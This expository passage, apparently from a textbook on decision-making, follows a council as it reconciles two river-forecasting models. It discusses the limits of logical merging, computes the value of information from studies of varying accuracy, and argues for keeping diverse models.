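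Counting changes also makes the result depend on how the council divides up the claims. If it recorded the east and west sluices separately, a mistake about both would count twice, and the council would be less likely to conclude that the sluices were shut. The number of situations to check doubles with every new claim. Logical merging is most useful for a few clear statements from sources that the agent has no reason to rank. If the agent knows that the gauge reader is usually right, it should use that information, which is easier with a method based on probabilities.

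### When agreement is worth the cost

How much the council should spend on reconciling its models depends on whether the answer could change what it does. If the council weights the models equally, doing half of each is worth 6. If one of the two models is right and the council could find out which, it would choose the best act for that model and get 9, so knowing which model is right is worth 3. A study that identifies the right model 80% of the time would raise the value to 1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4, a gain of 1.4. A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing for this decision, because the council would do half of each whatever the study found.

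The river also provides free evidence. One year's flow identifies the right model 90% of the time, so a council that can change its decision next year should pay little more than 1.4 for the better study. It can justify paying more before building a levee that it can't take down. For the student considering MIT, settling which worldview is correct wouldn't change the decision, since both imply that the student shouldn't apply.

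Another drawback of making models agree is that they then tend to make the same mistakes. Behzad and colleagues note that a varied set of equally accurate models can reduce the danger of relying on a single approach. It also lets people choose among the models for other reasons, such as fairness. The council can act on the reconciled forecast and still keep the original versions of A and B, in case the river starts to behave in a way that one of them described better.
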